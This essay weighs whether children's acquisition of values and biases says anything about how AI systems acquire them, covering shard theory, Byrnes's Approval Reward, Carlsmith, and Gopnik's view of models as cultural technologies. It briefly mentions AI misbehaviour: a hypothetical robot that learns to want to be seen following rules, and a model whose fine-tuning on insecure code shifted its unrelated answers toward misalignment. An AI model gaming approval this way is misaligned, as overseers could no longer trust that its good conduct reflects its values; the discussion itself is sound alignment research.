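The models in these audits are now old. Bai and colleagues ran their tests between December 2023 and May 2024, with a further check on GPT-4o, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models give such answers. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new social biases while trying out options and adapting to the results, a problem that a list of known stereotypes can't address.

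This could happen to any learner. Suppose a manager, human or artificial, hires from two equally able groups whose members each succeed half the time. If she tries one person from each group, there is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other will fail. If she then keeps hiring from the group that did well, she may never collect the evidence that would correct her. She would have formed this bias without observing biased behavior or reading biased text, and an audit built around familiar human prejudices would not be designed to test for it.

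## Arguments for and against reasoning from children to AI

Some researchers think the way children acquire values is the best available evidence about how an AI system could acquire them. Others think children and AI systems have so little in common as learners that the comparison is mostly misleading. The two groups disagree about learning in general and about what a language model is, so no single film or fine-tuning experiment can settle the question.

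### What two learners can have in common

Suppose two teachers, Anna and Ben, each put a hundred exam papers in alphabetical order. Anna looks through the whole pile for the earliest name, then through the rest for the next one, and so on. Ben sorts small piles and merges them. They solve the same problem by different procedures. A computer program can follow Ben's procedure on different machinery. The neuroscientist David Marr popularized this distinction between problem, procedure and machinery in the early 1980s.

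The sorted pile doesn't show which procedure produced it, but the procedure matters once the task changes. For a hundred papers, Anna has to compare names 4,950 times and Ben fewer than 600. For a thousand, she needs about 500,000 comparisons and he needs fewer than 9,000, a difference nobody could have predicted from the sorted hundred alone.

The similarity between a preschooler who favours one woman and a language model that favours one group is not evidence that a warning or a contradictory example would affect them in the same way. That would take evidence that they learn by a similar procedure, for instance that they make the same mistakes or respond alike when a researcher changes one part of what they see. Machinery can also matter, even when the procedure is much the same. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 learn in much the same way, but a preference for owls didn't pass between them because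 their weights differ.

### The case for learning from the human example

The most ambitious argument for the comparison comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a series of online essays in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which gives the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke, more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard and think human values consist of shards.

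Set out in steps, the argument for the comparison is roughly:

1. Humans are the only general-purpose learners known to acquire human values.
2. Genes cannot spell out most of these values.
3. People must therefore acquire most of them through experience, guided by fairly simple inborn rewards.
4. AI systems also learn from experience under fairly simple training rules.
5. The way people acquire values is therefore evidence about how AI systems could acquire them.

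If this is right, studying children could help AI research directly. Researchers could look for the rewards and experiences that lead a child to care about other people, and try to reproduce them in AI systems.

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, defends the claim about genes by imagining engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The trained system will represent trees somehow, but nobody knows before training where or in what form, so the engineers can't write code in advance that finds this representation and rewards the system for making more trees. The same problem arises for genes and a concept such as death. If the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random and learns from experience, the concept will form in an unpredictable place, and no inherited circuit can reliably connect to it. Turner argues that genes also can't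 directly detect thoughts about one's family or the perception that somebody has higher status. Genes can, however, wire up the senses. The nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places, so an inherited circuit could respond to a cute face.

One objection is that the concept of a person may always end up in roughly the same part of the brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in them, yet they evidently still care about other people.

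Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events of this kind at only 3 percent, which seems too confident. A later reviewer of the essay objected that other parts of the brain existed before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear, so learned ideas and inherited circuits do become connected. Turner conceded that the essay should have discussed this, but doubted that anyone knows whether genes can reach abstract concepts this way.

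*The heritability of human values* (2022) uses behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes account for differences between people, to criticise shard theory. Evidence that values are heritable is a weaker objection than it sounds, because genes can influence a trait without specifying its content. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, for example, but presumably no gene encodes algebra. Genes might influence values by affecting how quickly some part of the brain learns, or how rewarding a person finds company.

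One of Turner's own examples shows that "hard-coded" and "learned" are not the only possibilities. Ethologists once treated a chick's pecking as simply innate, but later research traced it to movements that develop inside the egg. The chick neither inherits a finished pecking programme nor learns to peck by watching hens. If some human values develop in a similarly indirect way, an AI system won't acquire them just from the experiences a child has after birth.

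Most proponents of the view that values are learned accept that the learner must start with something. *Value Internalization* (2024), which studies how a learner might acquire values from social reward, grants that this learning requires some innate motivation. The argument from children to AI therefore depends heavily on what that motivation is and whether AI systems have it.

### Learning what people do without wanting to do it

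Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Turner that the cortex mostly learns from scratch, but is much less optimistic about raising an AI system like a child. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hard-wired part that supplies goals and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this view and calls the hard-wired part the steering subsystem. This subsystem can matter a great deal even if it is small. A reply to *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing our inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

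Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised 2026) that good values require both suitable social instincts and suitable experience. On this view, a loving upbringing is not enough without the right instincts. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with gruesome results.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why observation alone isn't enough to teach values. Suppose you see Ahmed standing in a queue and learn that he wants ice cream, that queueing gets him some, and that nobody objects. If you already like ice cream, you now know how to get it. But nothing you have learned makes you want to queue for its own sake or think that people should. Byrnes argues that most people do pick up a bit of "should" from watching others because they have an inborn desire to fit in. A learner without that desire would treat Ahmed's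 behaviour only as information.

Byrnes attributes a lot of this desire to Approval Reward. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), it works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if the other person seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The effect then spreads to situations where you only imagine what she would think. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) adds a related Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure pleasant even if she isn't thinking about you. This reverses for enemies, whose suffering becomes pleasant.

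These drives are compatible with Turner's argument about genes. An inherited circuit doesn't have to find the concept of a person if it can respond to faces, voices and touch, which is roughly what Byrnes proposes. So even if genes can't specify a child's values, they may still give her a strong tendency to acquire values from the people around her.

Byrnes thinks that we tend to adopt the values of people we like or admire and sometimes reject those of people we dislike. This might explain why children adopted the attitudes of Skinner's actors, who were each warm to one woman, but not that of the cold man in the Polish study, who was warm to nobody. However, the two studies differed in many other ways. A direct test would be to make the actors likeable or unpleasant before they meet the women.

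The adult experiments fit Byrnes's argument less well. Observers in Schultner's sharing game took on a bias from choices they believed a computer had made at random, and they had no obvious reason to admire the computer or want its approval. If this was only value shaping, a learner with no social drives can pick up some social bias. Byrnes's argument therefore seems stronger for caring about people and following norms than for coming to prefer whatever others choose.

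His examples also don't fully support his argument. A wolf differs from a child in language, memory and much else besides its social instincts, so we can't tell which difference keeps it from becoming a good family member. The brain circuit Byrnes proposes for Approval Reward is a hypothesis, which he presents as a sketch. A more informative test would compare children who grow up in similar families but differ in how much they care about approval. If Byrnes is right, the ones who care more should pick up more of their parents' unspoken attitudes.

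A defender of shard theory could accept all of this and reply that developers choose an AI system's rewards, so if children need approval, developers can reward the system when people approve of it. Byrnes doubts that this would have the same effect. He imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and thinks the robot would come to want to be noticed following them. Repacholi and Meltzoff's babies, who held back only while the angry woman was facing them, behaved a little like this robot, but Skinner's preschoolers had evidently got past this stage. A developer would need to know how children get past it. Even a faithful copy of the human drives might not be enough, since Byrnes warns that they could produce different behaviour in a system without a human body, culture or pace of life.

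### Why language models are a different case

Language models don't fit the story about Ahmed, because pretraining turns what the model observes directly into what it does. If the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context, and a model that has only been pretrained writes the text it predicts. Byrnes points out that nothing like this happens in people. Someone who hears a sentence may learn to predict how it ends, but saying it takes a reason to speak and a separate set of signals to her mouth, so she can understand a racist joke without ever telling it.

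This difference in procedure makes a language model more likely to resemble a child in one respect, because it can reproduce both the prejudices and the kindness in its training text without any desire for approval. Byrnes grants that current models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they imitate people who have it. He doesn't claim to know whether this behaviour would last as models become more capable.

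He estimates that imitation accounts for 99 percent of a language model's competent behaviour, and illustrates this with invented chances of producing a difficult proof. They are 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining and 30 percent after all later training. Counting how often the probability doubles gives

log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 doublings in pretraining,

log₂(0.3 / 0.001) ≈ 8 doublings afterwards.

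By this measure, pretraining contributes 95 percent, but the last eight doublings turn a proof that almost never appears into one that appears nearly a third of the time. Similarly, pretraining may make it possible for a model to voice a prejudice, while the much smaller changes afterwards determine whether users ever see it. Byrnes expects his estimate to become less accurate if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever succeeds at a task, whether or not a person would have done it.

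In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a more hopeful reason to expect AI to be somewhat human-like. Natural selection couldn't make animals care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. A model pretrained on human writing plausibly already has something like our concepts of good and bad, so later training can draw on them.

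This also weakens the analogy between genes and engineers. Genes have to set up their circuits before the child has learned anything, whereas developers can wait until pretraining has formed the concepts and then look for them. Researchers have already found and blocked directions in a model's activity that contribute to misaligned behaviour. Carlsmith still thinks AI motives could plausibly be quite alien, since AI systems work very differently from people and sometimes behave very strangely. He adds that a system may not need human-like motives to be safe.

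### Models as a way of passing on culture

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues reject the comparison for another reason. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), they argue that language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have already worked out. Children also imitate, but they test ideas against the world and revise those that turn out to be wrong.

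Yiu and colleagues illustrated the difference by asking how someone might hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. A plant pot would work even though it has nothing to do with coffee, whereas a coffee lid wouldn't help. On problems like this, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85 percent of the time and adults 96 percent. The language models, which were from 2023, did much worse and tended to pick the lid. Because of their age, the result is weak evidence of what current models can do, and the argument now has to rest on how models learn rather than on what they can't do.

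In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises what millions of people have written, much as a price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. On his website, Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, describes language models as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

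On this view, a language model corresponds to the film in the preschool experiments, or to the television programmes in Weisbuch's study, rather than to the children. A child might learn racism by reading in a library full of racist books, though the library itself hasn't learned it. The most important question would then be what children pick up from talking to the model. This seems a useful correction, because a model that answers millions of people could spread one slant much further than any one adult could. Farrell and colleagues also worry that large models could make culture more uniform.

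But a model can pass on culture and still be a learner, just as a parent can. Adding one bad book to a library doesn't change the other books, whereas fine-tuning a model on insecure code changed how it answered questions about unrelated things. Explaining that requires a theory of how the model generalises, which the library analogy doesn't provide. The analogy also fits some AI systems better than others. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle seek out the truth for itself, and distinguish large models from "more agentive systems". Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear, because a model that tries things and learns from the results is no longer just summarising what people wrote.

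### How much experience, and what kind

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 22 million by her fourth birthday. In 2025, Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or more than a million times as many as the child has heard. Families vary a lot in how much they talk to children, but even a child who heard several times as many words would hardly change the comparison.

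This gap suggests that children and models learn language by different procedures, or that children start with much more built in. Some people describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which would count what is built in as part of the child's training data. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes rejects this comparison because he thinks the cortex has to learn from scratch. Counting words also leaves out most of a child's evidence about attitudes. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours by the age of four to watch faces and hear tones of voice.

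The difference in kind probably matters more for social bias. Nearly all of a model's pretraining text comes from strangers, and the model does not control what comes next. A child hears mostly from a few people she knows, and she can turn her attention from one to another. Byrnes suspects that children learn more about social life by watching people than by interacting with them, but he stresses that watching is active. A child decides whom to watch, guesses what they will do next and may later act out the scene with dolls.

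A child can also check what she has learned. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which four-year-olds tried blocks on a machine to work out which ones made it light up. Similarly, a child who has seen adults scowl at a neighbour can ask why, or play with the neighbour's dog and find that its owner is kind. In the update rule from the sharing game, what she learns this way would supply the term that pulls a biased value back towards the truth. But if the scowls lead her to avoid the neighbour, she misses the evidence that could correct her, like the manager who stops hiring from one group. Being able to act therefore protects a child from bias only if she uses that ability to test what she has learned about the people she distrusts.

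AI agents can now ask questions and act too, so this no longer clearly separates children from machines. Giving an AI system a childhood would still be slow if it had to wait for people to talk to it. Without that wait, Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system might run a thousand times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in a week. He suggests that it could instead watch videos labeled to show which characters deserve admiration. Developers might also be able to adjust directly how much the system admires each person, whereas parents can only hope that their child looks up to the right people. Developers would first have to find where the system represents those people. Turner thinks genes can't solve this problem, but developers could at least search for those representations once the system had started learning.
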